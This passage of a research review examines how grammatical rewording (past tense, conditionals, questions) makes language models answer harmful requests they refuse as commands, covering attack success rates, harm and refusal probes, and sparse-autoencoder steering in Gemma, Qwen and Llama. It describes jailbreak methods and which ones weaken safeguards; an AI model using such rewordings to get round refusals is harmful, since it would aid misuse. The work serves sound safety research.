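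Larger models were not reliably safer. In Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek, the larger of the two models had the bigger rise. The pattern was irregular in Gemma 2, where the rise was 60 points at 2 billion parameters (a size outside the main 16), 25 at 9 billion and higher again at 27 billion. Klerings and colleagues suggest that these larger models may be more prone to memorising surface patterns. Two sizes per family are weak evidence for this, especially as the sizes sometimes belong to different releases, such as Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.3 70B.

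Comparisons between model families need the same caution. Klerings and colleagues gave each model its recommended system prompt, if it had one, and the prompt for Tülu 3 describes it as a "helpful and harmless" assistant, which may have contributed to the small rise in Tülu-3 70B. A model that already answers many harmful commands can also show a small rise, because its rate has less room to grow.

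The test covers only 100 requests, all in English, and no closed frontier model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did test closed models, but those models date from 2024 and the test had no conditional form. In the past tense, their results were 84% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, both early models that reason at length before answering. Separate input filters for those models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. It is still unknown how a current commercial system would respond to the eight forms, and the range from 15 to 71 points can't be used to predict it.

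### Does a reworded request ask for something else?

Someone who thinks refusal depends on harm alone could argue that the rewording changes what the user wants, so answering would not be a failure. Rao and colleagues list requests about historical events among harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Klerings and colleagues told the model that reworded the requests to preserve their meaning, but the manual checks they describe concern grammar.

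A harmless history lesson is not scored as a success, which answers the simplest version of this objection. If a model explains how to commit a crime today, it matters little that the question was about the past.

But an answer can be harmful without answering the original request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about physical assault that led to an answer about assault on the internet. A judge looking only for harmful content would count that as a success. The study compared automated verdicts with human ones and found that a widely used kind of GPT-4 judge overestimated attack success by 27% on average. For *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers, excluding open refusals, that GPT-4o mini gave to disguised harmful requests, including past-tense ones. Only 73 of the 330 met their standard of a complete,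 on-topic answer to the original question, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Most of the disguises were far more elaborate than a change of grammar, so the share could be quite different for the eight forms.

How strict the standard should be depends on the question. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes standards ranging from any answer that is not a refusal to complete, working instructions. Someone estimating real-world danger needs a strict standard, which answers cut off at 300 tokens would often fail to meet. For finding out what triggers a refusal, a harmful answer with mistakes is still informative if the model was answering the same request.

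One way to check would be to give the judge the original command along with the answer to the reworded one. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, does this with WildGuard, giving the classifier the plain harmful goal instead of the disguised request. Klerings and colleagues do not specify which version they gave WildGuard.

The judges in the 2024 experiment scored every answer against the original request. One of them, Llama-3 70B, had instructions to accept an answer only if it contained specific harmful details that addressed the request. Its past-tense success rates were 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 88% and 53% under the GPT-4 judge. Some of the apparent successes therefore probably did not provide what was originally requested.

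Even 65% may be too high. Mu tested the same judging instructions with a different model, and humans had labelled only about 65% of the answers it accepted from the GPT-4o mini collection as successful. Such errors add up when one accepted answer in 20 is enough to count as success. GPT-4o's single-attempt rate of 57% avoids that problem. Subtracting 27 points, by analogy with the overestimate Liu and colleagues found for a similar judge, leaves 30%, compared with 1% for direct commands. The correction is crude, but a change of meaning would have to be much more common than this to explain the whole gap.

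The objection is also weaker for the conditional than for the past tense, which can turn a request into a history question. A good answer to "If someone wanted to bake sourdough bread, how would they do it?" would contain the same recipe as an answer to the command. Commands to produce a text are the exception, because when a command to write an article becomes a question about how someone would write it, general advice on writing is a reasonable answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this in the o1 models, which sometimes described how to write an article instead of writing one. Their attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, and worked best when the harmful content was general knowledge. Separate results for requests for information and requests for texts would show how much of the rise in ASR@10 remains after accounting for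 the objection.

A change of meaning could still explain why a model answers, even when the answer is plainly harmful. In successful attacks on the o1 models, the reasoning summaries included statements that the request might be harmful, but the models often answered anyway because it was a historical reference. This fits the account that form is a clue to the task. The request reads as history, but the answer still includes details that belong in a set of instructions.

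### The declarative form

Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful requests when they were phrased as commands, and 98 of them when they were phrased as statements with the same form as "I want to know how to bake sourdough bread". Its refusals were therefore not limited to harmful commands.

Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and declaratives may both state a harmful intent more explicitly. This could be consistent with the clean rule if a stated wish to do harm raises the model's harm signal $H$. It could also be consistent with a conjunction or a weighted sum, but then the form signal $S$ would have to respond to something broader than grammatical mood, such as whether the speaker is asking the assistant to do something. "I want to know" and "Explain" both make such a request, while "How do people bake sourdough bread?" might be idle curiosity.

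The declarative changes the sentence type and also expresses the speaker's wish, so the eight forms can't show which of the two affects refusal. Comparing a first-person question ("How do I bake sourdough bread?") with a third-person statement ("Some people want to know how to bake sourdough bread") would help. When the subject is harmful, the question should draw more refusals if the wish matters, and the statement should draw more if the sentence type matters.

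## Whether models recognise harm in requests they do not refuse

If a model refuses a harmful command but answers the same request phrased as a question, it either failed to recognise the harm in the question or recognised it and answered anyway. If it failed to recognise the harm, the clean rule can still hold, because changing the sentence form only lowered the harm signal $H$. A separate condition on form is needed only if $H$ stays high and the model no longer refuses. Even then, the conjunction, the weighted sum and the task account would all remain possible.

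Recognition also comes in degrees. A harmful question with $H = 0.4$ falls below the worked example's threshold of 0.5 but is well above the 0.2 of a harmless request. A researcher who measured $H$ would find the question on the harmful side and might conclude that the model recognised the harm but answered anyway. An experiment can rule out the clean rule only by showing that $H$ is about as high for the answered question as for the refused command.

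### The centroid probe on eight sentence forms

Klerings and colleagues looked for the harm signal with their centroid probe. They trained it on 70% of the JBB-Behaviors requests, all phrased as commands, and tested it on the other 30% in all eight forms. A probe trained only on commands can succeed on questions only if harm shows up in much the same way in both.

Before scoring anything they subtract the training average $m$ from every activation. If the training set has equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the two class averages then lie exactly opposite each other, and the score at layer $l$ simplifies to

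$$s_l = 2\cos(h_l - m_l,\ \mu^l_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^l_{\text{benign}}).$$

The probe therefore measures how closely a request lines up with the difference between the two averages. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction comes from the same kind of subtraction, so the probe might likewise detect the coming refusal instead of the harm.

The probe's accuracy was around 70% on commands and stayed close to that on the other seven sentence forms, although attack success varied widely between forms. This is evidence against the probe merely detecting refusal, because a probe that detected refusal should have done worse on the forms that models often answer. Klerings and colleagues show this pattern for three models, report similar trends in others, and conclude that the internal representation of harmful intent is stable across forms.

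That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Guessing would give 50%, so a probe at 70% has closed less than half the gap to perfect accuracy. The benign requests are partly to blame, because they share the topics of the harmful ones. The test set is also small. Thirty per cent of 200 requests is 60, and the 95% interval for one split is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{60}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.12,$$

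or roughly 58% to 82%. Averaging over several splits steadies the figure, and comparisons between forms are somewhat more precise because they use the same requests, but every split draws on the same 200.

Refusal could still depend on harm alone if the model's recognition of harm declined by a fairly small amount. Gemma-2 2B gave harmful answers to 24 of the 100 harmful conditionals when it answered each one once. If it had missed the harm in all 24, and the probe would otherwise have classified them correctly, accuracy would have dropped by 24 points on the harmful half but only 12 points overall. The experiment rules out a collapse of harm recognition, but not a moderate decline.

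Overall accuracy can also stay the same when the probe's harm scores fall. For example, the probe might correctly classify 21 of 30 harmful commands and 21 of 30 benign ones. If rephrasing them as conditionals lowered every score a little, it might correctly classify only 15 of the harmful requests but 27 of the benign ones, and the total would still be 42 out of 60. A defender of the clean rule would propose this kind of uniform drop. It would also explain why, in Gemma-2 2B, the forms with fewer refusals of harmful requests also had fewer refusals of borderline benign ones. Separate accuracies for harmful and benign requests, or the scores themselves, would show whether the drop occurred.

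The probe covers all the requests, whether or not the model refused them. The informative cases are the harmful requests that a model answered.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted requests by how the model responded to them. They studied Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B, and compared two positions in the input, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the fixed template tokens that follow it. At both positions, the model has processed the whole request.

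The study started from the observation that the models refused fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were left out. On AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests, the refusal rate fell from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2. This suggests that the models finish computing whether to refuse while processing the template. However, removing the template also makes the input unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar format.

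To see what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues computed two average activations at every layer, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared these averages with the activations for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, to see which average each group resembled more.

| Group | At the last token of the instruction | At the last template token |
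|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | closer to harmful, refused | closer to harmless, answered |
| Harmless, refused | closer to harmless, answered | closer to harmful, refused |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped mainly by whether the model refused it. In Llama-2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Of the nearby tokens examined, the last token of the instruction was the only one where both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests grouped by harm in all three models.

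This evidence is more direct than the centroid probe's because it concerns requests the models answered. But the grouping describes averages, not individual requests. In a later test, Zhao and colleagues flagged any request whose harm score at the end of the instruction was above zero. This flagged 93.9% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests that Llama-2 answered, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. By this measure, the two newer models did not recognise the harm in over 40% of the harmful requests they answered.

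The detector may be wrong in some of these cases. Zhao and colleagues note that zero is a convenient cut-off but not necessarily the right one. Different kinds of harm also have different directions, so averages from a narrow set of examples miss unfamiliar kinds. On a separate moderation dataset, the Qwen2 detector caught 21.5% of sexual content at first and 94.1% after the researchers added examples from the same domain. A low score can therefore mean that the measured direction is a poor fit for that type of harm, even if the model has recognised it.

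Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to accept new harmful requests, but its harm score for them hardly changed. Retraining, rather than a change in wording, caused this loss of refusal. The answered requests in the grouping experiment weren't grammatical variants of refused ones either. Both results show that something besides measured harm affects refusal, but they don't show that it is sentence form.

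### The reply inversion task

The grouping is only correlational evidence, so Zhao and colleagues looked for an intervention that would separate the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. They computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, measured at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction was the average for refused instructions minus the average for accepted ones, measured at the end of the template. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama-2.

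Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. A refusal alone therefore does not show whether the model now represents the request as harmful or has been pushed directly towards refusing.

In the reply inversion task, these two routes lead to different words. The researchers added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after each instruction and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm signal should make "Certainly" more likely, while a stronger push to refuse should make "No" more likely.

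On harmless instructions, the models normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the models reply "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The pattern held in all three models, though Zhao and colleagues had to reword the question for some of them because the smaller models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction.

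The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to the whole input because it had almost no effect when applied to the instruction alone. Because of this mismatch, the refusal direction may have acted partly on the reply itself, by favouring words like "No". That fits their view that this direction signals refusal, and the effect of the harmfulness direction doesn't depend on this explanation.

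If models represent harm and refusal separately, refusal could depend on another condition besides harm. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals of harmless requests than adding the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the harm signal is sometimes not enough by itself to cause refusal. The missing condition was probably not command form, since many of the harmless requests came from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. The added harmfulness direction may also have been too weak.

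### Harm, or the wording that goes with it

A probe that seems to detect harm may be detecting something that usually accompanies it. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports on probes trained to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones such as those in Alpaca. Their accuracy exceeded 98% on requests from the same datasets but fell sharply on others, sometimes almost to zero. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets.

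They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that instructions for making a bomb became instructions for making bread. Their probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless sentences, accuracy mostly recovered, reaching 83% to 100% on the two datasets tested, so the probes had relied heavily on sentence structure.

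If $H$ is measured by contrasting harmful commands with a looser mixture of harmless text, the resulting direction would partly encode sentence form. Turning a command into a question would then lower the measured harm even if the model's recognition had not changed. Zhao and colleagues' direction may have this problem, because their harmful and harmless requests came largely from different collections. However, it changed the models' explicit judgements of harm in the reply inversion task, which is some evidence that it encodes more than sentence form. The problem is less likely to affect the centroid probe, because Klerings and colleagues trained it on harmful and benign commands about the same topics. Neither mood nor topic could separate the classes, though particular words still could.

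Wang and colleagues also asked three models whether requests were safe, and the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones. They can evidently recognise harm much better than the probes suggest, but a model that judges a request well when asked may not make that judgement before an ordinary answer. Asking models the same question about requests in all eight forms would at least show whether this ability varies with grammar.

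Harm and refusal also separate when harmful and benign requests are more closely matched. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired harmful requests with benign ones of the same topic and grammatical form. When surrounding context reversed a refusal, 75–80% of the usual harmful–benign contrast remained at the request. Only 9–14% remained where the answer begins, compared with 26–30% when the refusal held. The wording of the request did not change, so it is less surprising that the harm signal survived at the request.

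### Rewordings that weaken the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues found that successful attacks using adversarial suffixes or elaborate prompt templates mainly lowered the refusal score, often leaving the harm score high. Persuasive rewording, however, could push the harm score below zero, and their detector flagged only 41.6% of the successful persuasion attacks on Llama-2, 65.0% on Llama-3 and 75.0% on Qwen2.

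In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the separation between harm and refusal in five model families. In Llama-3.1 8B, the harm and refusal directions were similar in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones. Three types of attack affected those late layers differently. Assigning the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but preserved the harm signal, and hiding the request in computer code lowered both. Rewriting the request's meaning made the harm signal negative but left the measured refusal signal active. That attack still succeeded, which is hard to explain on any account.

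The clean rule explains the attacks that lower $H$ without reference to sentence form. Rewriting and persuasion are also more like a change of grammar than a suffix is, because they alter the request's own words. But they change much more than grammar, since they add reasons or an innocent purpose. Of the eight forms, the conditional comes closest to doing this, because it can replace the speaker's own wish with that of a hypothetical person.

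Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned over the first 32 tokens of the answer, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code attack. They interpret this as the models recognising harm too late to change the answer. A simpler explanation is that harmful text produces different activations from harmless text, whether or not the difference makes the model more likely to stop. If the signal does reflect recognition, the clean rule can hold only for the moment before the answer starts.

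Results from a defence called circuit breakers are also evidence against a perfectly stable harm signal. The defence trains a model so that harmful content makes its activations incoherent. Klerings and colleagues tested two such models on the eight sentence forms. Harmful commands reliably triggered the breakers, while the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. If the breakers were tied to a harm signal common to all the forms, every form should have triggered them. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the forms may take different internal pathways, which is in some tension with their probe results. But the breakers were also trained on examples, and may have learned a pattern specific to commands.

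### A harm signal below the threshold

Translation shows what a gradual loss of $H$ could look like. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched in structure and length, into 17 languages besides English. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya-Expanse 8B. Under plain translation, the share of harmful requests that Llama did not refuse rose from about 8% in widely used languages to over 70% in languages with less training data.

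They then trained a probe for each language and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was at least 0.85 in many languages where refusal often failed, including Swahili, but approached chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Ifebi and colleagues therefore distinguish two failures: either the model encodes harm but too little of the signal reaches the refusal direction to pass the threshold, or the representation of harm itself breaks down.

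The first failure is compatible with the clean rule, even though the model appears to recognise harm without acting on it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it could stay high even if every harmful request scored lower than in English. Training a new probe for each language shows only that the information is somewhere in the activations. The directions that encoded harm were 40 to 65 degrees away from the English ones even in widely used languages, and nearly perpendicular to them in the rarest. Klerings and colleagues used a harder test in this respect, because their probe was trained on commands and had to work on the other forms without retraining.

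A decisive test for sentence form would take harmful requests that a model refuses as commands but answers as questions, and compare the strength of the harm signal within each pair. Questions usually end in a question mark, so the last token also gives a clue to form. Researchers would therefore have to measure how much the signal shifts between command and question in harmless pairs, and subtract that shift. Under the clean rule, the harm signal must fall in the pairs where the refusal disappears, and commands and questions with equally strong signals should be refused equally often. Under the other three accounts, questions should be refused less often than commands with equally strong signals.

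## Steering an imperative feature in Gemma-2 2B

Steering can test the effect of sentence form without rewording the request. Rewording might also change the harm signal $H$. If researchers find a feature that represents command form, they can strengthen it while the model reads a harmful question and see whether the model refuses. Klerings and colleagues ran this experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small chat model from Google. Strengthening one such feature made the model refuse every harmful question, statement and conditional that it had previously answered. Weakening the feature on harmful commands rarely led to a harmful answer.

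### Refusals before steering

Without steering, and with one answer per request, Gemma-2 2B responded to the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors as follows.

| Form | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 100 | 0 |
| Declarative | 98 | 2 |
| Question, present tense | 89 | 11 |
| Question, past tense | 83 | 17 |
| Conditional | 76 | 24 |
| Nominalised, future-tense and passive forms together | 257 of 300 | 43 of 300 |

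The model answered 97 requests across the seven forms other than the command, and these are the cases that steering could turn into refusals. The cases are not independent, because one request may appear in several forms. A quarter of them are conditionals and only two are declaratives, so a single percentage for all seven forms is very little evidence about declaratives.

The model also refused some of the borderline benign requests. Klerings and colleagues' percentages for benign commands are all multiples of four, which suggests the model refused 25 of the 100.

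### Tracing the refusal signal backwards

To find features that influence refusal, Klerings and colleagues used a method that Lee, Breck and Arditi developed on the same model in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025). Arditi's earlier work had found a direction $\hat{r}$ that switches refusal on and off. Lee and colleagues wanted to know what in a request makes the model produce that direction. They measured the refusal signal $R$, the strength of the activation along $\hat{r}$, at the last template token in a middle layer. They then calculated how $R$ would respond to small changes in layer 5, much earlier in the model.

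The tool for this is the gradient. For the layer-5 activation $x_i$ of token $i$, the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} R$ is a vector pointing in the direction of change that raises $R$ fastest. Each sparse autoencoder feature $j$ has its own direction $d_j$, and Lee and colleagues scored it by how well that direction lines up with the gradient, summed over the tokens of the request:

$$G_j = \sum_i d_j \cdot \nabla_{x_i} R.$$

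The score has a simple interpretation. If researchers add a small amount $\alpha$ of the feature to every token, the refusal signal changes by approximately

$$\Delta R \approx \alpha\, G_j.$$

A feature with a large positive score should therefore push the model towards refusal, and one with a large negative score away from it. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token, and the scores of all features can then be calculated by multiplication. Testing features by steering would take a separate run for each one. Both studies used features from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of sparse autoencoders with at least 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2 2B, so calculating the scores this way saves many runs.

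The approximation holds only for small pushes, but changing a model's answer takes larger ones, so researchers still have to test high-scoring features by steering. The score also does not depend on whether a feature is active in the request. Some earlier work at Anthropic multiplied a similar score by the feature's activation, which gives zero for an inactive feature. Without that factor, a feature can rank first because it would cause a refusal if it were active, even though it plays no part in how the model processes the request.

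### Features of harmful meaning

Lee and colleagues tried the method on three harmless requests that Gemma-2 2B answered: how to develop a strategy for hugging someone, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. They wrote the requests to be borderline, so that slight steering might make the model refuse.

Most of the top-ranked features related to harmful interpretations of the request. For hugging, the top five included features for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For the laboratory experiment, they included death and infectious disease, and for the payment, scams, concealment and fakery. The lowest-ranked features for hugging included friendly gestures, greetings and farewells.

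Strengthening the top features made the model refuse, and the content of the refusals matched the feature. When the scam feature was strengthened, the model responded to the question about payment by refusing to explain how to scam people. Strengthening the infectious-disease feature made it warn about a potentially dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on $R$. As a reader of the work commented, models can invent a plausible reason for a refusal after the fact, so the wording of the refusals is weaker evidence than the changes in $R$. Still, the steering seems to have changed what the model took the request to be about.

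In all three cases, the method mainly identified features that would raise $H$. None of the top five features for any request was clearly about sentence form, although two of the three requests were questions. This doesn't rule out an effect of form, because Lee and colleagues examined only three requests and looked closely at only a few features for each. One of the researchers called the examples "very cherry-picked" and expected the method to give less interpretable results for requests far from the border. The researchers also chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

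### Adding a filter for grammar

Klerings and colleagues were looking for grammar in particular, and they had reason to expect it in early layers. In an earlier study, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained probes for verb tense and aspect (whether an action is completed, ongoing or repeated) on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. The probes identified both properties with scores above 90% even before the first layer. When the task was to write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense without garbling the text 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen.

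For the refusal experiment, the researchers ranked features in early layers of Gemma-2 2B by how closely they aligned with the refusal gradient, then discarded any feature whose average activation was the same for every grammatical mood. They measured these averages on ordinary sentences from two collections unrelated to safety. The commands came from television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles, and the questions and conditionals came from a general corpus with grammatical annotations.

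Using separate text was a good precaution because a feature that differed between commands and conditionals only in JBB-Behaviors might be responding to harm, which could change when Llama-3.3 70B reworded a request. But the filter is loose, since it discards only features whose averages are exactly equal. The commands also came from different sources than the conditionals, so a feature for informal dialogue or editorial disputes could pass without responding to grammatical mood.

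Klerings and colleagues therefore had to choose among the remaining features, and they used the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can look up features. They chose a feature from layer 5 whose label begins "imperative forms of verbs" and also mentions actions and commands.

### How far to trust the label

These labels can be vague or inconsistent. Neuronpedia has two descriptions of one feature in the next layer of Gemma-2 2B. One is that it responds to modal and auxiliary verbs such as "can" and "have", and the other is that it responds to the terminology of grammar. These descriptions fit very different text, because most text that uses such verbs doesn't discuss grammar. Lieberum and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of feature quality.

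A label that correctly describes when a feature is active may still be wrong about what happens when researchers strengthen the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which covered the Gemma 2 family, found that features that respond strongly to a concept in the input are often relatively poor at producing that concept in the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features labelled as representing statements in which an AI disclaims being human or having certain abilities. In Gemma-2 2B, steering shifted the text into a collective "we" voice, which the label does not describe.

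Klerings and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the gradient to select features for their effect on refusal. But this method can't show that the effect comes from making a question look like a command. The feature may respond to commands in ordinary text yet cause refusal for some other reason when strengthened.

Researchers could check this by strengthening the feature on harmless questions and asking the model whether it has received a question or a command, much as models were asked about harm in the reply inversion task. They could also avoid automatic labels by steering with a direction computed from pairs of commands and questions that have the same content. The 2025 study of tense similarly used directions computed from sentences whose grammar was already known.

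### Choosing how hard to push

As Klerings and colleagues strengthened the imperative feature, $R$ first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to damaged activations and drifting topics, side effects they had also seen when steering tense.

They chose the strength for each feature based on $R$. To cause refusals, they used the strength that raised $R$ on conditionals furthest above its average for refused requests. To weaken refusal, they used the lowest strength that brought the average $R$ on commands below the average for answered requests. The two tests are therefore uneven, because only the first uses a strength chosen to maximize the effect on $R$.

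A change from refusing to answering also counted as a success for harmful commands only if the answer was harmful, while for benign commands any ordinary answer was enough. Some steering experiments use cruder measures. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model that steering had reduced to repeating apologies would count as refusing every time.

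### Strengthening the feature

Strengthening the imperative feature made Gemma-2 2B refuse all 97 harmful requests that it had previously answered. The researchers had chosen the strength using conditionals, but the result was the same for the 73 requests in the other six forms.

Klerings and colleagues also steered with three randomly chosen features, which turned an average of 18.21% of the answered harmful requests into refusals (53 of 291 attempts). An arbitrary disturbance evidently makes this model refuse fairly often, so some of the 97 refusals may have nothing to do with the imperative feature's meaning. But the gap between 18% and 100% is far too large for disturbance alone to explain.

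Three random features are a small sample, however, and a weak comparison. Klerings and colleagues picked the imperative feature from thousands because it lined up with the refusal gradient, so it would probably have outperformed a random feature whatever it represented. A stronger comparison would use features with equally high gradient scores that don't respond to grammar. Lee and colleagues' features for scams and infectious disease could serve, and since those also caused refusals, the imperative feature might not have a larger effect.

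The same steering made the model refuse 55.4% of the borderline benign requests it had previously answered, with rates ranging from 48.8% to 65.5% depending on the sentence form. The effect was weaker than on harmful requests.

These figures also suggest that the steering did more than turn questions into commands. The model refuses about 25% of benign requests phrased as commands, so steering that only imitated command form should raise refusals of the other forms to roughly that level. Instead, refusals rose to about half or more in every form. The steered feature may have represented command form more strongly than any real command does, or it may also have affected refusal in other ways.

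### Other features with the same effect

Nine features in the first few layers passed the grammar filter and could push $R$ past the levels that Klerings and colleagues set for refusal and for compliance. The table shows how often strengthening each feature turned an answer into a refusal. The feature labels are shortened.

| Feature label | Harmful requests | Borderline benign requests |
|---|---|---|
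| Imperative verbs, actions and commands | 100.0% | 55.4% |
| Directive phrases that point something out | 97.9% | 48.0% |
| Infinitive verbs for actions or instructions | 97.9% | 38.3% |
| Phrases that suggest actions or instructions | 96.9% | 38.9% |
| Phrases or clauses that begin with "how to" | 95.9% | 31.3% |
| Phrases that indicate what to do | 93.8% | 35.1% |
| Phrases or questions that start with "how to" | 90.7% | 26.2% |
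| Modal verbs and expressions of obligation | 82.5% | 19.8% |
| Queries or requests for information and suggestions | 78.4% | 18.1% |

The percentages are high partly because a feature had to raise $R$ substantially to appear in the list. The labels are more informative. Only the top one mentions the imperative mood, and several of the others fit questions at least as well as commands. If refusal depended on whether a sentence is a command, strengthening a feature for queries should not make the model refuse 78.4% of the harmful requests it had answered. Most of the labels have more to do with asking for instructions or guidance than with any one grammatical mood.

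That reading would also fit the model's frequent refusals of declaratives, since a statement like "I want to know how to bake sourdough bread" contains "how to". But the labels are too rough to show whether the reading is correct, and some of these features may overlap.

### Weakening the feature

The reverse test starts with the 100 harmful commands, all of which the model had refused. When Klerings and colleagues weakened the imperative feature, the model complied in some way with 23 of them, and eight of those answers were harmful.

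The 23% is the better measure of whether the feature affects refusal, because a harmless answer is still not a refusal, but the 8% is more useful for judging danger. Both are far below the 100% for strengthening. None of the nine features did much better when weakened, with harmful answers to between 0% and 14% of the commands. The imperative feature was in the middle of that range, although it had the largest effect when strengthened.

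The gentler push may explain part of the difference. But it brought the average refusal signal on commands below the average for answered requests, so if $R$ alone determined refusal, the model should have answered many more than 23. Some commands may have stayed well above the level at which the model refuses, even though the average fell. The model may also have other routes to refusal that $R$ does not measure. Joad and colleagues found several distinct refusal directions in a larger Gemma model, and a gradient taken from one direction would miss features that act only through the others.

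Weakening the feature turned 36% of refusals of benign commands into answers, or nine requests if the model had refused 25. The rate is higher than for harmful commands, even using the 23% figure, but it is based on very few cases.

Judging errors can also easily distort a small count of harmful answers. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested broader interventions on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B and found that a second automated judge rejected most of the harmful answers reported by the first. Klerings and colleagues guarded against such errors by reading the outputs themselves to confirm that they were harmful and not nonsense or off topic.

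### Replications in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B

Gemma-2 2B is small, so Klerings and colleagues repeated the procedure in two larger models. They computed a refusal direction for each model and searched for features that both influenced that direction and varied with sentence form. The next table compares the results. The strengthening columns cover requests not phrased as commands that the model had answered, and the weakening columns cover commands that it had refused.

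| Model | Feature label | Strengthened: harmful requests now refused | Strengthened: benign requests now refused | Weakened: harmful commands now answered | Weakened: benign commands now answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Imperative verbs, actions and commands | 100.0% | 55.4% | 8.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Instructions | 97.2% | 57.5% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Getting guidance or instructions | 98.2% | 43.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

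When the imperative feature was strengthened, all three models refused nearly all the harmful requests they had previously answered, along with about half of the benign ones. The main result is therefore unlikely to be specific to Gemma-2 2B. However, the refusal rate for random features was measured only in Gemma, and steering random features might cause more or fewer refusals in the other two models.

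Weakening the feature gave less consistent results. In Llama it had almost no effect on harmful commands and none on benign ones, but in Qwen it worked on nearly a quarter of the harmful commands. A feature can therefore strongly trigger refusal even in a model whose refusals barely depend on it.

The three searches also used different sets of features. For Qwen, Klerings and colleagues had sparse autoencoders for only four layers, and many of the features had no labels. The set containing the instructions feature has 131,072 entries, according to Neuronpedia, and comes from the chat model. For Llama, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the autoencoders in *Llama Scope* on the base model, before any safety fine-tuning. The Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B also come from the base model. As the steering shows, autoencoders trained on a base model can still find directions that matter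 in the chat model, but they may miss features that fine-tuning created or changed. One obvious candidate would be a feature that combines harm with command form.

The labels of the Qwen and Llama features concern instructions rather than grammar, but Klerings and colleagues rely more on the effects of steering than on the labels. They describe refusal in these models as sensitive to the "directive form" of instructions. This claim is broader than one about grammatical mood and fits Gemma's mixed labels better.

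They conclude that the steering results suggest "syntax is a necessary but not sufficient condition for refusal". The weakening experiments give little support for "necessary", at least for the features they tested, because Gemma-2 2B still refused 77 of 100 harmful commands after they weakened the imperative feature.

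## Whether the steering results show a conjunction

Klerings and colleagues read their steering results as evidence that refusal depends on "a conjunction of conditions", including harmful meaning and syntactic form. Their figures rule out a strict conjunction. They also rule out the clean rule, but only if the imperative feature carries no information about harm. The figures fit the soft conjunction somewhat better than the weighted sum, but exclude neither.

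### The clean rule and the strict conjunction

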